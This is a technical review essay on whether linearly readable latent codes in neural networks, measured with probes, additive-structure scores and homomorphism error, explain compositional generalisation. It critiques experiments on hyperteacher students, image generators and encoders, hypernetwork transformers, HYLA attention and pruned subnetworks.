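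A probe's failure on held-out tasks does not prove that a network has lost the code. If a student has memorised its training tasks, its activity could still contain the amounts of each subtask in a more tangled form. It is also a little puzzling that successful students keep a readable code so late in the network, because they no longer need the amounts once they have mixed the subtasks and applied the result to the input. A network that discarded the amounts at that point could generalise perfectly and still score badly on a probe of its last layers.

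When the number of training tasks changes, the scores may also move together because the probe trains on the same tasks as the student. If the researchers hold out 99% of the tasks, the probe has few combinations to learn from and may pick up coincidences like those in Barin Pacela and colleagues' three-concept example. Its score could then fall even if the student's activity were just as well organised. Training every probe on the same large set of tasks, separate from the test tasks, would remove this problem.

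The experiment on student size avoids this problem because the training tasks stay the same, and its correlations are nearly as strong. But wider students also give the probe more units to read from. Probing an untrained student of each size would show how much this matters.

### Four image generators

Redhardt and colleagues also looked for the correlation in four large pretrained text-to-image models, FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion. They wrote 27 families of prompts, each with slots to fill. Prompts in one family describe an object inside a container inside another container, such as a diamond in a treasure chest in a glass jar. Others describe animals in particular colours, or three animals made of different materials.

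The researchers scored each image by showing it to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a vision-language model, along with the possible contents of each slot. An image counted as a success only if Gemini correctly identified the contents of every slot. To score readability, they trained linear classifiers to predict the slot contents from the generator's internal activity and measured the classifiers' F1 on held-out combinations.

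A probe could recover the components from any layer that receives the prompt directly, so Redhardt and colleagues probed places that the information reaches only if the generator has learned to pass it on. In three of the generators, they probed the feedforward part of the second-to-last block. They combined activity from several stages of generation, including the last.

Families with more readable components had higher success rates in all four generators.

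| Generator | R² of the line |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 medium | 0.66 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.50 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.49 |

Each point in these plots is a family of prompts, so the plots compare easy and hard prompts within a single generator. They can't show whether generators with more readable codes are better at combining things. Roughly the same families were also difficult for all four generators, which suggests that much of the variation comes from the prompts. A prompt with three similar animals may be hard for the generator to draw and for the probe to decode for the same reason.

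The timing of the measurement is another problem. Near the end of the process, the generator's activity presumably reflects the picture it is about to produce. If the generator has left out the panda, a probe for "panda" should fail, whatever caused the omission. The probe and the judge would then agree because both are checking the same picture. A probe early in the process that predicted later omissions would be much better evidence that an unreadable code leads to failure.

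"Held-out" also has a weaker meaning here than in the hyperteacher experiments. The probe was not trained on the test combinations, but nobody controlled what the generators were trained on. Their training data probably didn't include a melon-eyed panda in a Hawaiian shirt, but it did include brown bears.

### Image encoders

Uselis and colleagues came closer to what the question requires by comparing more than two dozen pretrained image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a vector. Some, including the CLIP and SigLIP families, learned by matching pictures to captions, while the DINO family learned from pictures alone. They asked how closely the encoders' vectors follow the additive structure that their theorem predicts, and whether the encoders that follow it most closely also generalise best.

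They estimated a vector for each feature by averaging. For example, the vector for "blue" is the average over all pictures with a blue object, minus the average over all pictures. Adding the vectors for "blue", "square" and "large" to the overall average gives a prediction for a large blue square. The additive-structure score is the R² of these predictions.

Before calculating the additive score, Uselis and colleagues discarded directions that their linear classifiers did not use and rescaled the rest, so that no single direction could dominate. They show why the rescaling is needed with an invented example in which one feature accounts for nearly all the variation and the vectors contain no information about the other. The score is 0.991 without rescaling and 0.564 with it.

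The trained encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on three datasets (simple shapes, photographed objects and computer-rendered animals). An encoder with random weights scored lower on every dataset but still reached 0.12 to 0.42, so a fair amount of additive structure can arise without training. Training also made different features more independent. The average cosine similarity (zero means right angles) between the directions for different features was about 0.1 in the trained encoders and 0.32 in the random one.

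To measure generalisation, the researchers trained a linear classifier for each feature on 10% of the combinations and tested it on unseen combinations. Encoders with higher additive scores had higher accuracy on all three datasets, and the random encoder scored low on both measures. The relationship held when the classifiers trained on between 0.1% and 99.9% of the combinations, although it flattened where accuracy was close to perfect. It also held when the researchers replaced the trained classifiers with vectors from the encoders' text models, such as the vector for "a picture of a small object".

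This result is broad, but generalisation here, as in the theorem, means the accuracy of a probe. The correlation is therefore between the geometry of a set of vectors and how well linear classifiers transfer between those same vectors. The theorem already gives reasons to expect these to go together. The same classifiers also determine which directions enter the additive score, so a poorly trained classifier could affect both measures.

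The concepts are features of pictures, not operations, so the result bears only indirectly on latent codes. The encoders also differ in training data and in size, from about 22 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Better encoders might simply be better at many things, including producing tidy vectors.

### Homomorphism error

In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, An and Du (2026) proposed a measure that concerns operations more directly. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves a way of combining things. The logarithm is an example, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If a network represents language in this way, its vector for "jump twice" should be calculable from its vectors for "jump" and "twice".

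To test this, they train an operator, written $\star$ below, to predict the vector $h$ for a whole expression from the vectors for its parts. Homomorphism error is the average squared distance between the prediction and the network's actual vector:

$$\text{HE} = \text{average of } \lVert h(e_1 \circ e_2) - h(e_1) \star h(e_2) \rVert^2$$

An and Du use three kinds of operator, including a small neural network, and average the operators' errors. They calculate one error for modifiers such as "twice" and another for sequences such as "look then walk". Unlike a linear probe, the measure allows the parts to combine nonlinearly.

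They trained small transformers to turn such commands into actions, then tested them on commands with five to 12 actions. In most experiments, the training commands contained at most two actions. The experiments therefore mainly test generalisation to longer commands, which is not quite the same as generalisation to held-out pairs like AD in the grid.

The number of layers, from one to ten, had almost no effect on accuracy or homomorphism error. Training data mattered more. When the training commands had only one action each, accuracy was 35% to 47% and modifier error was 0.015 to 0.018. With two or more actions, accuracy was 40% to 60% and modifier error was 0.005 to 0.007. But commands with one action never contain "then", so a network trained only on them can't learn what the word means. This missing data is enough to explain the lower accuracy.

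In the main experiment, An and Du inserted up to 15 meaningless words into the training commands, as in "foo jump bar thrice". As they added more words, average accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%, and modifier error rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. Sequence error hardly changed. A curve relating modifier error to accuracy had an R² of 0.73. The support is weaker than the R² may suggest, because a sixfold rise in modifier error went with a loss of only five percentage points in accuracy. The noise An and Du added could also have damaged the vectors and the accuracy separately.

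#### Training on the measure

To test whether a well-structured representation causes better generalisation, rather than only correlates with it, An and Du then added modifier error to the training loss. Compared with networks that had the same random seed and amount of noise, the new networks had lower modifier error (p = 0.00011) and higher accuracy on long commands (p = 0.023). Sequence error also fell, although the training did not target it. An and Du conclude that reducing the error causes better generalisation.

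However, the training penalty could approach zero without the network becoming any more compositional. The operator receives the network's vectors for "jump" and "twice", and its target is their average. If the vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 4), the target is (1, 2). An operator that has learned to average will always match the target, however the network represents the two words. The penalty could also fall if all the vectors became smaller, since halving them would cut it to a quarter for the same proportional error.

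Sequence error has the same weakness, because its target is the average of the two parts. In the formula for modifier error, the operator receives only the vector for "jump". This makes the prediction less trivial, but that vector is still half of the target.

The extra training may still have helped. Many penalties that keep a network's activity small or smooth improve performance on new data, and this one might work in the same way. One could check this by applying the penalty to randomly paired words that don't form a phrase. If accuracy improved as much, compositional structure would not be the reason.

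### Data, scale and difficulty as common causes

A strong correlation between readable codes and generalisation can easily arise when a third factor affects both. Here are invented results for six networks, three trained on little data and three on plenty.

| Training data | Readability | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Little | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Little | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Plenty | 0.90 | 0.97 |
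| Plenty | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Plenty | 0.98 | 0.97 |

A straight line through all six points has an R² of 0.95, as high as most in the hyperteacher experiments. But among networks with the same amount of data, readability does not correlate with generalisation.

Redhardt and colleagues' results could have this form, because they deliberately varied data and size. The natural test is to compare students that differ only in their random starting weights. Redhardt and colleagues trained three such students for each setting but plotted only the averages, which hides any relationship among the three. The comparison would need many more than three students, but one hyperteacher run takes only four to ten minutes on a single graphics card.

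Task difficulty could also affect both how readable the codes are and how well the network generalises. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that some pairs of image features are much harder than others, and that some are consistently hard across datasets. This matters most for the image generators, where every comparison is between tasks. Generalisation can also change for reasons that may not involve the code. A network that succeeds through an equivalence of the kind Pruthi and colleagues found might have no readable code for the individual operations.

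Generalisation, or the training that produces it, could also make the code more readable. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) provides some evidence about this by following probes through the training of a network on an arithmetic task. One probe predicts the leading digit of a value calculated from the input number. Early in training, it already did better on this network than on a random one, as one would expect if the network needed this information before it could generalise. But the probe's score kept rising long after the network had generalised, so at least some of the later improvement in readability was not needed for generalisation. If the same happens with latent codes, someone comparing networks at different stages of training could mistake a by-product for a cause.

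Other results support the idea that structure itself helps. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, a design that keeps the computation for each image feature separate beat the others on almost every pair of features. The separation was built into the design, so this result doesn't depend on comparing probe scores. But *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) cites several studies that found little benefit from separating features.

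If a structural score only reflected a network's general quality, accuracy on familiar kinds of examples should predict generalisation at least as well. *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (2022) makes this comparison for networks that process sentences. Its score measures how closely a network's computation resembles a tree, in which the vector for each phrase depends only on the words in that phrase. On two of three datasets, this score correlated more closely with performance on new structures than accuracy on familiar kinds of examples did. This makes general quality a less convincing explanation for the link between structure and generalisation, at least in these networks. However, the score measures how a network groups words and does not identify the operation it applies to them.

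## When a network has a readable code and still fails

The correlation between readable codes and generalisation has exceptions. In some trained networks, a probe can read the subtasks, or the features of a picture, on combinations that were absent from training, even though the network gets those combinations wrong. One clear case would show that a readable code does not guarantee generalisation. Several experiments look like such cases, but the networks fail for different reasons, and sometimes the probe's task was easier than the network's.

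### A transformer that fails on three pairs

The most direct example is the grid of six subtasks from Kobayashi and colleagues, with its 12 training pairs and three held-out pairs. A task takes 16 numbers and returns one. Each subtask $m$ is a 16×16 matrix of weights $\theta_m$, and a task mixes two of these matrices, for instance 0.6 of A and 0.9 of D. The two amounts always lie between 0.5 and 1 and add up to 1.5, so neither subtask can fade out of the mixture. The mixed matrix $W(z)$ multiplies the input, the result passes through GELU (a smooth version of ReLU, written $\sigma$), and fixed weights $a$ combine the 16 values into one answer:

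$$y = a^{\top} \sigma\big(W(z)\,x\big)$$

The researchers also rescale $W(z)$ to keep the outputs in a reasonable range.

A standard transformer learned the training pairs fairly well but failed on AD, BE and CF. Yet a linear regression fitted only to activity from the training pairs could recover $z$ on these three pairs. Kobayashi and colleagues report both scores only in plots. They conclude that the network identifies the subtasks in a way that carries over to new pairs, but can't use them to calculate the answer.

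Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the failure. The researchers tried networks with up to six layers and vectors of up to 256 numbers, and kept the settings with the best average score on the held-out pairs themselves. Choosing the settings this way should have favoured the network.

The design of a transformer doesn't rule out a solution either. Kobayashi and colleagues describe a single layer with six heads that could execute any of these tasks. In head $m$, the attention score equals $z_m$ and the value matrix computes $\theta_m x$, so the heads together produce $W(z)x$. The feedforward part then applies GELU and the fixed weights. This construction uses linear attention and starts with $z$ already written into a token, so it shows only that a transformer could execute the task once it had the code.

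### Replacing the second half with a hypernetwork

Kobayashi and colleagues then built a network in which the transformer now outputs a code of six numbers instead of predicting the answer. A hypernetwork uses this code to generate a small network with one hidden layer, which processes the new input. This version never receives the true $z$, and training still reduces only the error in the final answer.

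Unlike the standard transformer, the new version generalised to the held-out pairs. The probe could read $z$ from the residual stream of both networks, so its success doesn't distinguish the network that generalises from the one that fails. The new version also had a lower error on the training pairs, so some of the standard transformer's trouble was not specific to new combinations.

Two further tests compared what the networks had learned. In the first, both networks received examples of functions with the same general form but with weights unrelated to the six subtasks. The hypernetwork version failed completely, while the standard transformer had modest success. This suggests that the standard transformer had partly learned to estimate a function from any examples it receives, without relying on the six subtasks. The hypernetwork version's failure is less informative, because its code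 of six numbers can produce only a six-dimensional family of weight matrices, so it could hardly have done well on arbitrary functions.

The second test changed the training pairs.

| Training set | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Connected | AB, BC, CD, DE, EF, AF |
| Disconnected | AB, BC, AC, DE, EF, DF |

Each subtask appears in two pairs in both sets, but the disconnected set never pairs A, B or C with D, E or F. The hypernetwork version did much worse on held-out pairs after training on this set, as expected if it composes subtasks. The standard transformer's score hardly changed. Kobayashi and colleagues reasonably treat this as further evidence that it had not captured the structure of the tasks, though its score was already poor and had little room to fall.

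### Why a probe might succeed anyway

If the standard transformer never learned the six subtasks, it is odd that a probe can read them. One possible explanation is that $z$ comes almost for free with any attempt to fit the examples. GELU has the property that $\sigma(u) - \sigma(-u) = u$. Subtracting the answer for $-x$ from the answer for $x$ therefore removes the nonlinearity:

$$y(x) - y(-x) = a^{\top} W(z)\,x = \sum_{m=1}^{6} z_m \,(a^{\top}\theta_m x)$$

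Apart from the rescaling, the right-hand side is a weighted sum of the amounts in $z$. Multiplying each input by its output and averaging over many examples isolates the same linear part, even if the prompt contains no exact opposites, because the inputs are symmetric around zero. The average has 16 entries, which is normally enough to recover six amounts.

A network that used the examples to fit a straight line to the function would contain this information, and a linear probe could convert it into $z$. The formula is the same for every pair, so the probe would work about as well on AD as on AB, even if the network had learned nothing about A or D. A linear probe on the raw prompt couldn't recover this information, because that requires multiplying inputs by outputs, which attention can do but a linear probe can't. A poor score on the raw input, like the one in Redhardt and colleagues' few-shot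 experiment, therefore doesn't rule out this explanation.

The standard transformer's modest success on unrelated functions also fits this explanation. But curve fitting can't explain everything the transformer does, because a pure curve fitter should do about as well on held-out pairs as on training pairs, and the transformer does not. A direct test would be to train a transformer only on unrelated functions and then fit the probe to its activity on the grid. If the probe still recovered $z$ on held-out pairs, its success would be weak evidence that a network had learned the subtasks. Kobayashi and colleagues report neither this baseline nor one with random weights.

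### The right code and the wrong calculation

Mittal and colleagues tried to distinguish failures caused by a bad code from failures to use a good one. They compared a standard eight-layer transformer with a version split into two parts. The first part, a four-layer transformer, summarises the worked examples in a single vector. The second part, either another four-layer transformer or a feedforward network, receives only that vector and the new input. The split prevents the network from comparing the new input directly with the examples, a shortcut that could replace working out the task.

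They used a wide range of tasks, including these five:

| Task | What the code should specify | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | The slope of a line | Inputs spread three times as widely |
| Sum of three sine waves | The height of each wave | Inputs spread three times as widely |
| Raven's matrices | The rules of the puzzle | Combinations of rules |
| Alchemy, a game | How potions change stones | Combinations of rules |
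| Gene targeting, with real cell data | Which one or two genes the experimenters targeted | Pairs of genes |

The split gave no general advantage. When the inputs were more widely spread, every network did much worse on regression, though the standard transformer declined slightly less than the others. On new combinations of rules or genes, all the networks did fairly well and about equally. The large failures therefore came from unfamiliar inputs, so the study provides less evidence about unfamiliar combinations than its conclusion might suggest.

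One explanation for the failures was that the first part had not found the right code. Mittal and colleagues tested this by adding a training signal that rewarded the network when a linear map could predict the true variables from its code. This made almost no difference, apart from small gains on Raven's matrices. In most tasks, a linear probe could already read the variables from the code without that signal, and much better than from the raw examples.

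They then replaced the second part with the true function. In linear regression, for instance, a linear map converted the code into a slope, and the network multiplied the slope by the input. This greatly improved performance on unfamiliar inputs and effectively solved most of the tasks. The exception was a nonlinear regression task, where the code had to specify all the weights of a network with 64 hidden units. Mittal and colleagues suspect that such a code is too hard to infer from examples.

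The ReLU network described earlier multiplies by approximating squares with 50 straight segments between 0 and 1. Above 1 it extends the last segment, so it gives about 5 for the square of 3 instead of 9. Its code could therefore contain exactly the right slope for a regression problem, and the network could still get the answer wrong for a large input.

In the Alchemy task, Mittal and colleagues also tested whether the second part uses the code. They ran the network on two tasks whose rules differed in one component, copied part of the code from one run to the other, and checked whether the answer changed to fit the new rules. They could produce the correct changes in the split network but not in the standard transformer. A failed search doesn't prove that the standard transformer has no such code, since it could be spread across many layers and tokens.

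Kobayashi and colleagues attribute their hypernetwork's success to the separation of task inference from task execution, but Mittal and colleagues' networks have the same separation and did not benefit from it. The form of the execution stage, which differs between the two studies, may matter more than the separation. In Kobayashi and colleagues' network, this stage has the same form as the functions it must compute, with one hidden layer and linearly mixed weights. This is close to supplying the true function, although the network must still learn the matrices. Putting an ordinary network after the six-number code would test whether the form matters more, but Kobayashi and colleagues did not try this.

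### Readable features without additive structure

A code can also be readable but organised in a way that doesn't carry over to new combinations. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image networks from scratch to identify two features of a picture, such as a digit and its colour. These features are not operations, but the experiments make it easy to vary how many combinations a network sees.

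With three values per feature and two training partners for each value, the training set contained six of the nine combinations. The networks were close to perfect on these six and much worse on the other three. For example, accuracy at recognising digits fell by about 78%. These results are generous, because the researchers used the test combinations to choose the best point in training.

They then measured how easily a linear probe could read the features, and how closely the network's vectors followed an additive structure. The pattern depended on the share of combinations in training:

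| Share in training | Accuracy of the probe | Additive structure | Network's accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | Little | Around chance |
| 25% to 75% | About 100% | Emerging | 60% to 80% |
| Above 75% | About 100% | R² above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle row, the features are perfectly readable, but the network still makes many mistakes. The workshop paper *Beyond Decodability* also distinguishes features that a linear probe can read from features that combine additively.

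However, the probe was trained on pictures from every combination, including those the network had never seen. Its perfect score shows that some linear readout works for all the combinations, but, as in the four-point example, the training combinations alone might not be enough to find it.

The network's own answers also come from linear readouts, which were trained only on the training combinations. The middle row therefore compares two linear readouts of the same vectors, with the probe trained on more combinations than the network's readouts. Kobayashi and colleagues used a stricter procedure, training their probe only on familiar pairs, and in their transformer it succeeded on new ones. Under that procedure, the probe here would probably have failed on many of the same pictures as the network.

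#### What additive structure would allow

If the vectors are exactly additive, two training partners per value can be enough. Suppose the network has seen a red circle, a blue circle and a blue star. It can calculate the vector for a red star from the other three:

$$v_{\text{red star}} = v_{\text{red circle}} - v_{\text{blue circle}} + v_{\text{blue star}}$$

The parts for "blue" and "circle" cancel. Longer chains of this kind can supply every missing combination. Uselis and colleagues proved that a linear classifier can then identify both features perfectly in every new combination, if the directions for the different values are sufficiently independent. In practice, their networks needed far more than two partners, because the vectors became strongly additive only when training covered most of the grid.

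#### More pictures or more combinations

The same researchers argue that the variety of combinations matters more than the number of pictures. In one test, quadrupling the number of pictures still left accuracy 60% to 80% lower on new combinations. But this test paired each value with only one other. If every 3 is red and every 7 is blue, a network can learn both labels from colour alone, and more such pictures don't help it learn to recognise digits.

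Other results support the argument better. With 60,000 pictures of coloured digits, accuracy on new combinations rose from 66.0% to 95.1% when training covered 80% of the combinations instead of 40%. In another experiment, a vision transformer was trained on 92% of the combinations of abstract shapes and colours. Doubling the number of pictures from 60,000 to 120,000 lowered its accuracy from 66.0% to 57.3%.

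Greater variety made the vectors more additive and the answers more accurate, but the change in training data could have caused both.

### Naming the task

A network can also have a readable code because someone supplies it. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (Fehr and Torr, 2026) studies puzzles made of rows of coloured cells. A hypernetwork receives three examples of a transformation, such as flipping or filling a block of cells, and outputs the weights of a tiny network with about 1,400 parameters. The tiny network then transforms a new row. In one version, the hypernetwork also receives an identifier, a fixed random vector for each of the 14 transformations.

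Training included only single transformations. The test used ten compositions, such as mirroring a pattern and then filling it.

| Measure | Without identifier | With identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trained transformations, whole row correct | 57.4% | 93.0% |
| Compositions, whole row correct | 1.00% | 0.05% |
| Compositions, single cells correct | 75.5% | 67.7% |
| Linear probe identifies a trained transformation from the generated weights | 60.9% | 100% |

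(An appendix gives 63.2% instead of 67.7% for what appears to be the same condition.)

The identifier made the generated weights perfectly readable and helped on familiar transformations, but lowered the scores on compositions. This is only weak evidence that a better code led to worse generalisation, because neither version solved more than about 1% of the compositions. A network can also get many cells right without composing anything, since some transformations leave much of the row unchanged. Fehr and Torr measured readability only on trained transformations, so the probe's 100% doesn't show that the two parts of a composition were readable.

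For a composition, the hypernetwork received the sum of the two identifiers. It had never received a sum during training, so it could not have learned what one means. A sum also loses the order of the steps, so "mirror, then fill" and "fill, then mirror" have the same identifier, and only the examples show which step comes first.

The identifier may also have made the examples less useful in training. If the identifier determines the transformation, the hypernetwork can do well in training without learning to infer the task from the examples, and then does badly when the identifier is unfamiliar. One could test this by pairing the identifier for one transformation with examples of another and checking which transformation the output follows. Fehr and Torr found that removing the identifier raised the share of correct rows from 0.3% to 9.1% on transformations missing from training. But three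 quarters of those correct rows came from one transformation, copying a pattern, and training had included a multicoloured version of it.

Supplying the code doesn't always hurt. Redhardt and colleagues' hyperteacher students received the true amounts of each subtask and could generalise almost perfectly. Unlike the hypernetwork in the puzzle study, these students had been trained on many mixtures of subtasks, and so on codes that combine several subtasks.

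### How this fits with the correlations

Redhardt and colleagues found a strong correlation between how readable the codes in hyperteacher students are and how well the students generalise. The failures above are compatible with that result once we account for where each probe reads, what it was trained on and what the rest of the network can do with the code.

Whether a network counts as readable can depend on which layer is probed. For hyperteacher students that received the true amounts, a probe of the input would have found no correlation between readability and success, because even the failing students had a perfect code there. The codes of successful and failing students differed only deeper in the network. Kobayashi and colleagues do not say which layer of the residual stream they probed. Information can stay in the residual stream because no later layer removes it, so their probe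 may have read a code that the later layers ignored. Probing every layer of both their networks could show whether the readable code appears at the same point in the computation in the failing network as in the successful one.

The probe's training data can also change whether a code counts as readable. If Redhardt and colleagues had also trained their probes on the held-out tasks, as Uselis and colleagues did with held-out combinations, some of the failing students' codes might have looked perfectly readable. Generalisation therefore correlates with having a code in a form that carries over to new tasks, which is a narrower property than containing the information.

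The last difference is the networks' ability to execute the tasks. Some hyperteacher students received only worked examples and still generalised well without a built-in hypernetwork, but they were larger and often trained on hundreds of combinations. Kobayashi and colleagues' standard transformer had two layers, vectors of 128 numbers and only 12 training pairs. With so few pairs, learning each one separately may be easier than learning a general way to mix subtasks. Training on more combinations could improve both the code and the network's use of it, which would produce the correlation. A small training set could still leave a network with a readable code but no general method of execution. Nobody has tested this by increasing the number of subtasks and pairs in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiment.

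The other explanations have had more direct tests, though often on different tasks.

| Possible cause of failure | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The network has the wrong code | Mittal and colleagues trained it to predict the true variables | Almost no gain |
| Later stages use the code badly | Mittal and colleagues substituted the true function | Large gains, chiefly on unfamiliar inputs |
| The second stage has an unsuitable form | Kobayashi and colleagues added a hypernetwork | Success on new pairs, but the separation changed too |
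| Training has too little variety | Uselis and colleagues added combinations but not pictures | Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 95.1% |
| The probe reads a by-product of curve fitting | Only the unrelated functions bear on it | Unresolved |

The second row is the strongest evidence that execution can fail despite a good code, but it mostly concerns new inputs. To test this on new combinations, one could freeze Kobayashi and colleagues' standard transformer, take the probe's estimate of $z$ on a held-out pair, and pass it to the true hypernetwork. Accurate answers would show that the code was good enough and that the transformer failed to use it.

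Inaccurate answers would suggest that the code contained errors that the probe's score didn't reflect. As with the hyperteacher students, this can happen even when the score is high. A probe that identified the right subtasks but guessed 0.75 for both amounts would get an R² of about 0.95 on the three held-out pairs. The true amounts can be as far apart as 0.5 and 1, so a network that treated every such mixture as an equal one would calculate the wrong function.

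## What happens when the mechanism is changed

Probes can't settle whether a network uses a latent code, so researchers have also changed the networks. They have redesigned and retrained networks, removed parts of trained ones, and edited a network's activity while it runs.

Redesigning a network, removing a part and editing a code support different claims. If a redesign strengthens the supposed mechanism and the network improves more on held-out combinations than on familiar ones, this is evidence that the mechanism is responsible for generalisation. But the retrained network may solve the task differently, so this is weak evidence about how the original network worked. Removing a part shows whether a trained network relies on it, but not what the part contributes. Editing is the best test of whether a network uses a code, because the hypothesis predicts a specific new answer that most damage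 to the network would not produce. An edit can also provide evidence that the code is responsible for generalisation if the result is a held-out combination. Showing that a code can be read from the network requires only a probe, not any of these changes.

### Attention with a single head

The latent code that Schug and colleagues propose has one number per attention head, so a layer with a single head can't mix operations. They trained transformers with different numbers of heads on SRAVEN, their symbolic version of Raven's matrices. Accuracy on held-out combinations was noticeably lower with a single head. They show the size of the drop only in a plot. The plot doesn't include accuracy on familiar combinations, so the single-head networks may have been worse at SRAVEN in general.

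A single head also makes it harder to collect information. Subtraction depends on the order of the two numbers. Two heads can retrieve the numbers separately and store them in different places. One head returns a single weighted average, and if it attends equally to a 6 and a 2, the average is the same in either order unless the vectors also record their positions. Several rules have this problem, so accuracy could drop even if the scores played no part in specifying the rule.

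### A nonlinear version of attention

Schug and colleagues also tried to strengthen the mechanism. For a fixed code, ordinary attention can only apply a linear operation to each token. Their modified layer, HYLA (short for Hypernetwork Linear Attention), uses the code to generate a small network with a hidden layer:

$$y_q = \sum_k \Big( \sum_{h} a_{h,q,k}\, O_h \Big)\, \text{ReLU}\Big( \sum_{h} a_{h,q,k}\, V_h x_k \Big)$$

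HYLA uses the scores $a_{h,q,k}$ to mix the value matrices $V_h$, applies a ReLU, and then uses the same scores to mix the output matrices $O_h$. It also rescales the scores for each pair of tokens so that the code always has the same overall size. It has no more parameters than linear attention.

Such a layer can compute more with a single code. For two positive numbers, ReLU(*a*) − ReLU(*a* − *b*) equals the smaller of the two, which is how the fuzzy-logic task defines "and". Schug and colleagues therefore expected HYLA to represent the terms more efficiently and combine them better.

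HYLA generalised better than softmax attention. On the hardest fuzzy-logic split, HYLA scored 81.1 and softmax attention scored 63.3 (R² multiplied by 100). On SRAVEN, a four-layer HYLA network solved 69.1% of problems from held-out combinations, compared with 56.6% for softmax attention. The networks differed little on familiar fuzzy-logic functions, so the fuzzy-logic gain was mostly specific to new combinations. HYLA's advantage on SRAVEN was clearest in small networks with less training data.

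Schug and colleagues trained versions with only some of the changes to see which mattered. All the versions in this table rescale the scores across heads, and the errors are standard errors over three runs.

| Other changes to linear attention | SRAVEN, accuracy (%) | Fuzzy logic, R² × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 ± 2.5 | 68.9 ± 5.1 |
| ReLU only | 55.4 ± 0.3 | 56.9 ± 4.3 |
| Code also mixes the output matrices | 56.5 ± 0.2 | 84.5 ± 5.3 |
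| Both (HYLA) | 69.1 ± 1.9 | 81.1 ± 7.8 |

On SRAVEN, neither change helped without the other. On fuzzy logic, mixing the output matrices was enough, and adding ReLU made no detectable difference. A version with neither the rescaling nor the nonlinearity still scored 79.4 ± 7.4, which doesn't support Schug and colleagues' claim that the fuzzy-logic gain requires both. The nonlinearity therefore seems unnecessary on the task that best fits their explanation for why it should help. This may be because the feedforward layers already provide enough nonlinearity to compute "and".

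Multiplying out the two sums suggests another explanation for the fuzzy-logic result. Without ReLU, the operation that the layer applies to a token is

$$\Big( \sum_h a_h O_h \Big)\Big( \sum_g a_g V_g \Big) = \sum_h \sum_g a_h a_g\, O_h V_g.$$

Ordinary attention with eight heads mixes eight products, each combining a head's output matrix with the same head's value matrix. This version mixes all 64 pairings, so the same eight scores can specify a wider range of operations. The wider range would still be a benefit of a stronger hypernetwork, but it can't explain the SRAVEN results, where the same change had no effect by itself.

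Extra capacity elsewhere in the network can also help. Schug and colleagues replaced the feedforward layers with a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of several feedforward networks. Linear attention's accuracy on SRAVEN rose from 56.3% to 64.3%, although the error was 4.3 points. Softmax attention gained only about one point. On fuzzy logic, the experts made almost no difference to either. The results depend heavily on how the layer normalises its scores. When HYLA used softmax across tokens instead of rescaling across heads, its SRAVEN accuracy fell to 38.2%.

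The redesign shows that some changes to how the code acts can improve generalisation. The comparison covers only performance, so it doesn't show whether the versions that generalised best also had the most readable codes, which would be better evidence for the proposed mechanism. Kobayashi and colleagues' hypernetwork had a larger effect, turning failure on held-out pairs into success, but it changed several things at once.

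Schug and colleagues also trained language models with 50 million parameters on 130 billion tokens of web text. HYLA predicted text better than linear attention and came close to softmax attention. This is encouraging for the design, but ordinary text prediction doesn't separate new combinations from familiar ones.

### Cutting out a subtask

Lepori and colleagues worked with networks that had already learned odd-one-out tasks, each with a rule that combined two conditions. The conditions for pictures included "inside", "touching" and the number of shapes, while the conditions for sentences were about whether particular words were singular or plural.

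For each condition, the researchers searched for a small set of weights that could judge it alone. They kept the trained weights $w$ fixed and gave each weight an adjustable number $s$, which determines how much of that weight to keep. For "inside", the search minimises

$$L_{\text{inside}}\big(w \odot \sigma(\beta s)\big) + \lambda \sum \sigma(\beta s).$$

The first term is the error on a task where only "inside" matters, and the second penalises keeping many weights. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its own value. During the search, $\beta$ rises to 200, which pushes each of these values towards 0 or 1. If $s = 0.02$, the network keeps about half of the weight when $\beta = 1$, but 98% of it when $\beta = 200$. If $s = -0.02$, it keeps only 2% when $\beta = 200$. At the end, the researchers keep the weights with positive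 $s$ and set the others to zero.

If the network had separate parts for the two conditions, the selected weights should be good at "inside" and bad at "touching", and the full network with those weights deleted should be good at "touching" and bad at "inside".

The selected weights behaved as predicted in every network, but this is weak evidence because the same search also found such weights in untrained networks. With millions of weights to choose from, the search can build a detector that the network never used, much as a powerful probe can learn the labels by itself. Deleting the selected weights was more informative. It reduced untrained image networks to chance performance, and in untrained language networks it often harmed performance on the wrong condition.

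| Network | Conditions with a significant deletion effect | Effect of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (images) | 3 of 6 | No clear benefit |
| Wide ResNet50 (images) | 2 of 6 | Not tested |
| BERT-Small (text) | 3 of 4 | More consistent separation |

Each condition is counted separately in each task. Lepori and colleagues also tried a vision transformer, but it did not learn any of the tasks well enough to test, so the evidence about transformers comes from BERT-Small, a four-layer language model. ResNet50's results for "inside" and "touching", the pair they use to introduce the method, did not differ significantly from those of untrained networks. In the task that combined "touching" with number, ResNet50 seemed to have a separate part for "touching" but not for number.

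The comparison with untrained networks also somewhat favors the trained ones. The researchers chose the search settings that produced the strongest deletion effects in the trained networks, then reused those settings on the untrained ones. A fairer control would repeat the whole selection process for the untrained networks.

Some of these networks appear to rely on separate weights for separate conditions. But the experiment did not test them on unseen combinations, and Lepori and colleagues leave the link to compositional generalisation to future work. They cite an earlier study by Csordás and colleagues in which weights selected on one part of a compositional dataset often failed on other parts. A network can therefore have separate parts without reusing them in new combinations.

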